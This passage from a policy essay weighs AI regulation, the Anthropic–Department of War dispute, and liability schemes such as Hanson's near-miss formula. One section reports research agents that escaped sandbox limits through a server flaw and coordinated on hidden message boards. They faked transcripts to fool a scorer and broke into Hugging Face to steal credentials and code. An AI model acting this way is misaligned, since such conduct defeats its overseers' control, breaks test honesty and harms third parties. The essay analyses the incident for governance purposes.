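Alexander answered in the comments that his tenfold markup already covers this friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan replied that they were modelling different things. In Strange Loop Canon, he accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but insisted that friction limits a company's speed and so can't be treated as a tax.

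The difference matters because growth compounds. Suppose a developer's effective computing power grows tenfold each year. A 2 percent tax leaves it 2 percent behind, however long the tax lasts. If the rules instead make the growth 2 percent slower, the developer is 13 percent behind after three years, and if they make it 10 percent slower, the developer has half the computing power it would have had. These gaps amount to delays of about three weeks and three and a half months. Alexander estimates that America's lead in computing power is worth one to two years, so even the larger delay would use up no more than about a third of it. Krishnan is right about the form the loss takes but doesn't show that it is big enough to change the result.

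One of Krishnan's readers commented that the leading developers already do nearly everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, the rules would add little burden because they would change little, and both *C* and *e* are small. Krishnan doubts that the current proposals would reduce the danger much. Alexander concedes that regulation is neutral to harmful in most possible futures, but thinks there is a long tail of futures in which it prevents extinction. He says that refusing such rules to save 1 or 2 percent is like picking up pennies in front of a steamroller.

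Alexander agrees with the sceptics about rules like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. He thinks this would burden thousands of small organisations and discourage many from using AI at all. A fixed duty on a few companies with enormous budgets doesn't have these effects, so writers who call AI regulation expensive ought to specify which kind they mean.

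### Acting early or waiting

In a post of October 22, 2026, Tyler Cowen wrote that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, because much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive. Overregulation, he said, "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), which reports the post, notes that he gave no data and didn't define how much oversight would be too much.

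Cowen's argument has some force if rules are hard to loosen once adopted, since each year without a bad rule is then a gain. But it treats too little regulation now and too much later as errors that balance out. That works for harms people can recover from, but if the dangerous years come early, decades of strict rules afterwards won't make up for them. Cowen also doesn't always favour waiting. According to Townhall, he and Alex Tabarrok, an economist and longtime critic of the FDA, signed a 2026 open letter titled "We Must Act Now".

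Crawford's history can also support acting early. The drug law of 1938 followed a disaster, and the stricter one of 1962 followed a near escape. Alexander makes the corresponding argument about AI, saying that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so a low-burden rule that halves the chance of one also lowers the chance of harsh regulation afterwards. A visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment similarly argues to technology's supporters that regulation is inevitable and that delay will only produce worse laws. Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?*, which reports his view, nevertheless presents a case for keeping calm.

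To escape this dilemma, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, propose in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that the government avoid overregulation in the short term while building up its ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Competent institutions take years to build, so waiting until the danger is clear would leave too little time.

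Winter and Bullock want companies to report more to the government, employees to have secure ways of raising concerns, and allied countries to share information about risks. Governments would build the capacity to test models before release, and would write standards for protecting them from theft. Winter and Bullock also want legal definitions that officials can update more quickly than a statute, which would help with thresholds that go out of date. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended their essay in *Import AI 456* (Clark 2026) as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

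This is a good answer to the knowledge problem, since a few experienced testers should catch the sort of mistake the government made over Fable. It is less convincing about incentives. Their list includes mandatory government testing, which is hard to describe as a negligible burden if a release has to wait for it. Officials can also stretch definitions that they are able to change quickly. Winter and Bullock write that virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing when the stakes are this high, but a sceptic worries that some measures make the odds worse.

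Building regulatory capacity may also expose regulators to the blame that makes them over-cautious. Nobody can blame an official for failing to stop a dangerous model when no office has the power to stop one. Once such an office exists, its staff will know that after the first accident people will ask why they didn't act.

The early FDA did something close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. In 1937 it couldn't block a drug, but its hundreds of field agents tracked down about 95 percent of the poisonous antibiotic. Crawford estimates that the death toll might otherwise have passed 4,000. The following year, Congress gave the agency the power to approve drugs. People who expect official capacity to turn into official control can cite this sequence, although the review introduced in 1938 was light, and Crawford thinks it did little harm.

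## The state as a source of AI danger

An over-cautious agency keeps good products from people, but a government could also make AI more dangerous than companies would on their own. Sceptics who accept that AI could cause extinction rely heavily on this possibility, which appears in the formula for judging a rule as *s*, the added chance of catastrophe.

On public-choice grounds, *s* might be large. Armies, police forces and spy agencies want to use AI, so the government would be regulating a product that it also buys. Officials tend to favour the projects and companies they already know. Any powers a government takes in the name of safety also pass to whoever wins the next election.

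### How a safety law could backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses four short stories about a fictional agency, the AI and ML Safety Administration, to illustrate specific ways regulation could raise that risk. Its author presents the stories as patterns, not predictions, but strongly expects more than one to appear if governments regulate AI heavily.

In the first story, Alice works on safety at an AI company and fears that its new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The agency won't approve the model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings. Her manager agrees that this hardly matters, but the company needs the approval, so he orders her to fix the recognition problem and drop everything else.

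Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent without safety staff and 7 percent with them. If compliance takes a third of their time, and their results are proportional to the time they spend on safety work, the risk rises to 8 percent. The rule then reduces overall risk only if it prevents more than one percentage point elsewhere. The loss is smaller if the company would have cut the safety work anyway. In the story, Alice and a colleague had already spent three months on her worry without finding anything, and her manager's boss was losing patience.

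In another story, the agency rations computing power. It refuses a group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally, but approves huge requests from the leading AI companies and from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. This can happen without corruption because the application forms suit organisations with long-standing government contacts, and officials regard those organisations as national assets. The EU's AI Act is a real example of governments sparing their own projects. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

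The third story begins with a hit film about an AI that kills everyone. Frightened legislators shut down the American labs, some of the researchers move to India and Australia, and China continues its work. Within four years the danger is as great as before, but the work now happens in countries that care less about safety. In the last story, a law bans the training of large models without a licence, which eliminates the useful open models. Everyone has to buy AI from a few companies, and the three largest come to make more than half of all American manufactured goods and dictate policy to the government. The story dates the ban to 2025, but Congress passed no such law.

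These stories can't show how often such things happen, but they do show how much the danger depends on the kind of regulation. An agency can hold up a model or ration computing power only if companies need its permission, and they wouldn't need it under a law that only required them to publish their safety plans. Alice's problem could still arise under a disclosure law, because writing reports would take staff away from research, but it would be much smaller.

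### What governments want from AI

In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI favours governments that want to watch and control people. He says American law gives little protection to data people share with banks, phone companies and email providers. He overstates this somewhat, since the Supreme Court has required a warrant for most phone-location records since 2018. But he is right that the government has never had enough staff to examine everything it can legally collect.

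AI could remove that limit. Patel estimates that having a model watch all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States would cost roughly $30 billion a year. He assumes that the model examines one frame every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million frames per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, that comes to about $315 a camera. He expects the price of any given ability to fall tenfold each year, so the same job would cost $30 million three years later. These figures leave out the cost of collecting the video, much of which belongs to private owners.

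Dictators have also needed large numbers of people to obey them. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) notes that one percent of East Germans served as informants, in addition to the full-time secret police. Human subordinates sometimes refuse orders. Patel's example is the East German border guards who did not shoot when crowds crossed the Berlin Wall in 1989. An AI bureaucracy could be loyal to whoever trains or instructs the models. Solving alignment in the narrow sense of making AI systems do exactly what they are told would remove the safeguard of human refusal.

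Patel therefore thinks that safety advocates have been naive to ask for regulation. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a law built on them would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs, or a threat to national security because it refused to help with mass surveillance. They could even forbid developers to give a model moral principles, by arguing that a model that might disobey is an autonomy risk. As a precedent, he notes that after 2001 Congress let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the National Security Agency interpreted that to cover every phone record in America.

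Legislators can meet part of this objection with better definitions. California's SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover an opinion about tariffs. But someone still has to judge whether a model might cause such an incident, and a dishonest official could exaggerate the chance.

Even if today's officials read a law honestly, later ones may not. If each president has a 10 percent chance of abusing the power it grants, the chance that at least one of the next five will do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If one abuse in a hundred led to a permanent catastrophe, such as a government that nobody could remove, the power would add about 0.4 percentage points to *s*. A rule that removes a tenth of the danger would still be worth having when *p*, the chance of catastrophe without the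 rule, is 10 percent, because it would prevent one point. When *p* is 2 percent, it would prevent only 0.2 points and do net harm. Congress could make the law expire after one term, which would cut the chance of abuse to 10 percent but also end the protection.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 provided some evidence for these fears. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In September 2025 the department insisted that Anthropic's model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans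 or for lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The company refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to it.

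The government carried out the first threat. Between February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it plainly covered only customers' use of Claude in their contracts with the department. On March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

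Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws.

| | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by two votes to one |
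| Effect | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the department exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The California judge, Rita Lin, called the government's record slim. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The judges in Washington read the other law to cover any supplier who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, and held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified. They also treated the department's failure to follow legally required procedures as a harmless error, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to accept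 the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

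The department had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's terms. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Patel says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned the deal down. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the company and the department had argued about whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad.

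But ending the contract would have dealt with all of that. Barring contractors from using Claude in non-military work did nothing to make weapons more reliable. According to Wiblin (2026), the 80,000 Hours interviewer, the government also accepted from OpenAI the same termination terms it had found intolerable from Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined civil-liberties groups in supporting Anthropic in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

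The case is strong evidence that officials will stretch a security law, but weaker evidence against AI safety laws, because the government didn't need one to act. A president can already pressure a developer through procurement, export controls, antitrust cases and permits for the power plants that data centres need. If half the abuses in the earlier arithmetic would have happened under existing laws, the new power adds only about 0.2 points to *s*, and the rule roughly breaks even when *p* is 2 percent.

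Safety arguments did play a part later. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to let the ruling stand, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A company that publicly describes its product as dangerous gives the state an argument for controlling it.

There is some sign of favouritism too. On September 30 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a review of future military technology, and chose as co-leaders Elon Musk, who owns one of Anthropic's competitors, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. A federal judge called the committee's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The non-profit that runs the review says participants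 gain no advantage in winning contracts, and the lawsuit over the review's secrecy is unresolved.

### Giving the state a limited say

Tyler Cowen proposes a compromise in *A simple model of AI governance*, a short Marginal Revolution post from March 2026. He trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any administration, but he expects a government that feels it has no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore accepts the perpetual interference that Ball quoted, which is meant to give officials both a feeling of control and some actual control.

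To illustrate what his model depends on, suppose a takeover does 100 units of harm (an invented figure). Let *t* be the chance of a takeover and *c* the harm that interference does if there isn't one. The expected harm is 100*t* + (1 − *t*)*c*.

| Government's role | Chance of takeover (*t*) | Harm from interference (*c*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| Limited | 10% | 5 | 14.5 |
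| Extensive | 5% | 40 | 43 |

Limited interference is the best option because it makes a takeover much less likely. If it reduced the chance only from 40 to 38 percent, expected harm would be 41.1, and the government would do better to stay out.

Cowen gives no evidence that a small say satisfies officials. It might lead them to seek more, since an office of AI inspectors has staff, inside knowledge and a reason to ask for more power. The Department of War already had a contract with Anthropic, and the company had given up all but two of its conditions, when the department moved against it. Cowen could answer that the department lacked control over the uses it cared about, and that it tried to punish the company without taking it over. But if officials count two exceptions as having no say, the mild interference Cowen would accept may not satisfy them.

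In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball gives four reasons for letting the state manage the risk of catastrophic misuse. Large-scale death and destruction are bad. Protecting people from them is one of the state's main purposes. The judgment-proof problem, as in his $5 trillion example, leaves companies with too little incentive to prevent such harm. And the state will get involved anyway, because no national-security agency will ignore a model that could serve as a weapon. He suggests the last reason may matter most, and he cites the fight over Anthropic as an example of what he fears. The worst outcome, in his view, is a state that keeps advanced AI for itself and a chosen few, which would give it an unprecedented tool of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits.

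This explains how public choice can lead the same writer to accept one AI rule and reject nearly all the others. Ball opposes laws on algorithmic pricing, discrimination and addiction because he expects existing law and private adjustment to solve most of those problems. Not much happens if Congress ignores them. But officials have strong interests of their own in models that can attack power plants and banks, so agencies will act if Congress doesn't. The alternative to a narrow law is then that agencies seize control, which also carries some chance *s* of a disastrous takeover. If that chance were 0.5 percent with no law and 0.2 percent with a narrow one, the law would cut the danger by 0.3 percentage points even if it never stopped an attack.

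Ball says that most libertarians who share his fear of the state deny that the catastrophic risks exist, which he thinks gives them a little more time at best. Patel takes the danger of AI seriously but still leans towards having no regulator. He grants that some regulation is inevitable and that it could help companies coordinate, but he can't see how to design an agency that a would-be despot wouldn't want to seize. He would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws limiting what the government may do with AI.

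Whether a law restrains officials or gives them more power probably depends on its wording, and the Anthropic cases are a rare natural test. The department treated the same company as a risk for the same conduct under two laws. It lost under the law that required an adversary and won under the one that covered any person. The results support both Patel's warning about vague terms and Ball's hope that a narrow law can restrain officials. But two cases before different judges are limited evidence, and the full appeals court may still change one of the results.

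In a reply to Ball published by Truth on the Market on May 5, 2026, Kristian Stout argues that even Ball's preferred rules are too broad. He objects that the private bodies Ball wants would need licences, access to company systems and the power to demand information and revoke certificates, so the state would still back them. These bodies would also inspect whole systems, although in Stout's view the danger of misuse lies in particular abilities and who can use them. He suggests that providers watch for suspicious use of the most sensitive abilities and perhaps check the identities of customers who use them, as banks do. Governments would punish specific kinds of misuse and otherwise let defensive AI spread, because people need capable systems of their own to protect themselves.

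Stout's plan deals only with misuse. Its identity checks would create a record of who uses powerful AI and for what, which a government intent on surveillance would want. Stout admits that such checks raise their own concerns. He also leaves Ball's fourth reason mostly unanswered, since agencies that want to control AI as a weapon may not be satisfied with knowing who uses it.

### Private power and the unprepared state

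Marc Andreessen said it was hypocritical to support government control of AI and then oppose it once the Pentagon tried it. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, replies that people can care about how a government gets involved as well as whether it does. Someone who wants a fire chief to be able to close streets for safety can object when he closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but not the sceptics' worry, because whoever gives the fire chief that power can't choose the next chief. Wiblin recognises the tension in another example, where a person thinks cities should decide on zoning but lives under a mayor who blocks all new housing.

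The writer Ben Thompson had argued that a government would inevitably crush any company that built something as powerful as nuclear weapons and then set conditions on its use. Wiblin thinks this may describe how powerful people behave but doesn't make their behaviour right. The same caution applies to Cowen's model. If officials will lunge unless they get some control, people could either give it to them or strengthen the courts and laws that would stop the lunge.

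Safety advocates such as Scott Alexander expect governments to overreact after a catastrophe, and an unprepared state is likely to do so more crudely. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, comes closest to explaining why in full. Hammond, a former anarchist who came to value the state, expects governments to be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion" once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. He recommends a capable government that changes along with the technology, because a weak one doesn't produce liberty. Switzerland is highly decentralised and has strong institutions, whereas Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order.

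The government's impossible demand over Fable in June fits this argument. The dispute with the Department of War fits it less well, because preparation makes a government more competent, which helps only if its aims are good. Hegseth's officials knew what they wanted, and a better-staffed AI agency under the same president might have pursued Anthropic more effectively.

Leaving AI to companies also concentrates power. Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should control the military. Wiblin accepts this is a real question, although he notes that Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly under the existing contract. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. But even when the public supports a limit, an executive chose it, and voters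 can't remove him if he later chooses a worse one.

Patel relies on competition to limit private power. He says that nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence. He would not accept private control if a single company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers that nobody else could match, but he expects many companies to stay close to the frontier. His objection to state control is much weaker if that expectation is wrong. Competition would also make surveillance easier, because a government that one developer turns away could find another, or run an open model a year or so later. Patel acknowledges this, which is why he wants law to restrain the government where companies can't.

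Restraining companies is compatible with restraining the state, and Amodei treats public safety and the balance of power between state and society as separate subjects for legislation. Congress could require developers to guard against catastrophic misuse and, in the same law, forbid the government to use their models for mass surveillance. The surveillance ban would be harder to pass, because the agencies that want such surveillance are few and organised, while the people it would protect are the kind of large group that Olson expected to remain unorganised.

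## Liability for harm and near misses

Regulation sceptics tend to fear courts less than agencies, although courts are also part of the state. A court usually acts only after somebody has suffered harm, so officials can't delay a product by guessing what it might do, and legislators don't have to decide beforehand how dangerous AI is. Each company also chooses its own precautions.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Touro law professor Gabriel Weil gives another reason to rely on liability. A rule can only require precautions that officials already know about, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods or wait for them. Weil was responding to the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want lawsuits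 mainly to fill gaps until governments write safety rules for frontier AI.

Legislators may not need to agree about the risk, but the developer's own estimate of it matters a great deal. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $1 billion, and a developer could halve its probability by spending $5 million. If the real chance is 2 percent, the precaution saves $10 million on average. A developer who thinks the chance is 0.2 percent expects to save only $1 million and won't take the precaution. Weil would deal with overconfidence by requiring developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer also has to judge the risk.

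### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Most of these lawsuits would fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. A victim suing for negligence has to prove that the company was careless, while under strict liability he only has to prove that it caused the harm.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters even for a careful company. Suppose a developer wants to run a risky test that is worth $3 million to it after it has paid for every reasonable safeguard. The test still has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 million accident, so outsiders bear an expected loss of $5 million. Under negligence, the developer owes them nothing because it was careful, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million, so it cancels the test.

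Cancelling is right unless the test also benefits outsiders. If the public would gain $4 million from what it reveals about dangerous models, its total value is $7 million and it should go ahead. For reasons like this, van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that a government can reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, without excusing companies from paying for harm.

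He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts. In a negligence trial over AI, the court would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where the experts disagree, and it would probably consider only whether the company followed established practice. American courts already apply strict liability to some unfamiliar dangers, and Robin Hanson gives dynamite and pet tigers as examples. A judge would have to decide whether to treat training or deploying an advanced model the same way.

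Ordinary damages compensate the victim, and courts sometimes add punitive damages to discourage the conduct. Economists justify the addition on the ground that some injurers escape liability. If only one harm in four leads to a judgment, a company that pays ordinary damages bears only a quarter of the harm it does, so the total award should be four times as large. American law mostly treats punitive damages as punishment for outrageous conduct instead, and requires malice or recklessness.

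### Hanson's formula

In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes foom, or explosive AI self-improvement, as a long chain of unlikely events. An AI system told to improve itself would have to find a huge, secret improvement that worked across many tasks and kept producing gains. It would have to become an agent with broad aims, and those aims would have to change radically. Its owners would have to miss or ignore all this until the system could hide its plans from them or resist their control. Hanson infers that for every full disaster there would be many near misses, in which one of these events did not happen.

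Invented odds illustrate his reasoning. If a disaster requires eight things to go wrong, each with an independent one-in-two chance, then on average all eight go wrong once in 256 attempts, and six or seven go wrong 36 times. If companies had to pay for those 36 near misses, and paid more the closer they came to disaster, they would work to avoid the one case that nobody could make them pay for.

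He proposes strict liability for certain harms done through AI, with damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

Here *D* is what the company owes, and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero, so that a near miss that did little damage still costs something. *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

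- the system was improving itself
- it was agentic (it pursued goals by taking actions of its own)
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Legislators would only have to argue about *M* and *F*. Hanson later added that the victims should not get much more than *D*, and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. He presumably meant *H* rather than *D*, since *D* is the full amount owed. He would also require companies to insure themselves against awards they couldn't pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, said that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide, he "could see it actually helping".

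### The attack on Hugging Face

Hanson's scheme had no good test case until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It kept many of the agents built on them off the internet and meant them to work alone, but let them install software through a shared internal server. In May, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for one another on that server, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

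According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

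The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

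By July 8 the agents had built a new message board and were online again. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to derive the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But a published paper on the test led them to expect that the scoring program would also check how they got the codes. They began looking for ways to fool it, and some searched for clues at Hugging Face.

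About 700 agents joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had found its code.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed this publicly on July 21.

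METR's account is the more independent one, though it has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### What the formula would charge

| Hanson's condition | Evidence from the incident | Did it contribute? |
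|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | The agents were taking a hacking test | No |
| Agentic | They chose their own steps for days | Yes |
| Wide scope of tasks | A general model, but a narrow test | Arguable |
| Intentional deception | They worked on faking their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of those METR evaluated had small fakes | Probably |
| Negligent monitoring | Staff let the test run on after the June alert | Probably |
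| Values changed greatly | Cheating grew more common in training, but nothing suggests a radical change | No |
| Fought owners for control | They got round OpenAI's controls repeatedly, but METR and OpenAI don't describe them resisting a shutdown | Arguable |
| Stole property | Credentials, private data and code | Yes |

Two of these, deception and monitoring, need more argument. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, and not obviously people, but the attack grew out of that effort, so the deception contributed to the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It could still argue that its staff made a reasonable decision given what they knew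 in June.

That gives an *N* of 4. With invented values of $5 million for *H*, $10 million for *M* and 3 for *F*, OpenAI would owe $15 million × 81, or $1.215 billion. If none of the conditions had contributed, it would owe $15 million.

A low *H* is plausible because the agents reached little customer content. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they reached five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. But *H* also includes the cost of the clean-up. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. If a court accepted that figure as the harm, *D* would be $8.9 billion.

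The arguable conditions matter even more, since each one triples the damages. If a court counted both, *N* would be 6 and OpenAI would owe $10.9 billion. The lawyers would therefore spend most of the trial arguing over phrases such as "wide scope of tasks", which Hanson doesn't define. Agency is also a poor warning sign now, because companies sell agents for ordinary office work, and the agency condition would triple the damages for an accident with any of them.

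People would still disagree about risk under this formula. Someone who thinks foom is nearly impossible might set *F* at 2, making the bill $240 million, while someone as worried as Yudkowsky might choose 10, making it $150 billion. But they would at least be arguing about one number in a statute, and the optimist has an extra reason to compromise because he expects high values of *N* to be rare.

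### Weil's punitive damages

Weil also wants companies to pay for near misses, but he would have a jury estimate the danger directly. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

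For the Hugging Face attack, a jury would reach the same $1.215 billion total as Hanson's formula if it found a 0.12 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Nobody knows whether that probability is too high or too low. Weil accepts that this is a serious problem but argues that regulators face it too. An agency makes the same estimate when it decides how strict to be, and it does so before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury has seen a particular system fail in a particular way.

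Weil's approach fits more cases than Hanson's. If a criminal used a company's agent to steal data, Hanson's formula might count only the agency and the theft, and so charge $135 million, even if the same model could have helped to shut down a power grid. A jury following Weil could take that danger into account. Weil would also set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely. Stopping chatbots from insulting customers would not reduce any grave danger, so an insult should not lead to large punitive damages.

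American law is an obstacle to both schemes. Nobody has shown that OpenAI acted with malice, and recklessness would be hard to prove. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit OpenAI's punitive damages to about $45 million on $5 million of harm. In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but a legislature can't overrule the Court on the Constitution. Hanson's formula may have an advantage, because the Court objected partly that defendants had no fair warning of the size of the award, and a company could read the formula in advance.

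### When the company can't pay

Near-miss damages avoid the problem that nobody can sue after extinction. But a company can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes, after a much smaller disaster. In Dean Ball's example, the company is worth $800 billion and the attack does $5 trillion of damage, so the victims can recover at most 16 percent of their losses.

That weakens the company's incentive to take precautions. A precaution that cut the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would save the world $50 billion on average but save the company only $8 billion, so the company would not spend $20 billion on it.

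Near-miss damages could supply the missing incentive if near misses were common enough. The company does not pay for $4.2 trillion of the harm in each catastrophe. If there are 50 near misses for every catastrophe, and the same precautions prevent both, a court could make up the difference by charging $84 billion for each near miss. If there are only five, it would have to charge $840 billion, which is more than the company is worth.

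The numbers are much worse for extinction. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the host, Daniel Filan, notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which puts eight billion lives at $80,000 trillion. Weil gives the example of a system with a 0.01 percent risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001 percent risk of human extinction. The expected toll is 8,100 deaths, so the punitive damages would be $81 billion, which Ball's company could just about survive. It could pay in full for an extinction risk of up to one in 100,000.

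Christiano's estimates of takeover risk are thousands of times higher than that. At such levels, damages for a near miss would take everything the company owns, whether the risk was one in 10,000 or one in ten. The prospect of ruin would still make the company try hard to avoid near misses, which might be worth a lot, but it would have no further reason to make its failures less dangerous. Weil's scheme therefore works best for people who think the risk is real but small. Someone who accepts estimates like Christiano's and rejects regulation can't rely on damages alone.

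### Rare and hidden near misses

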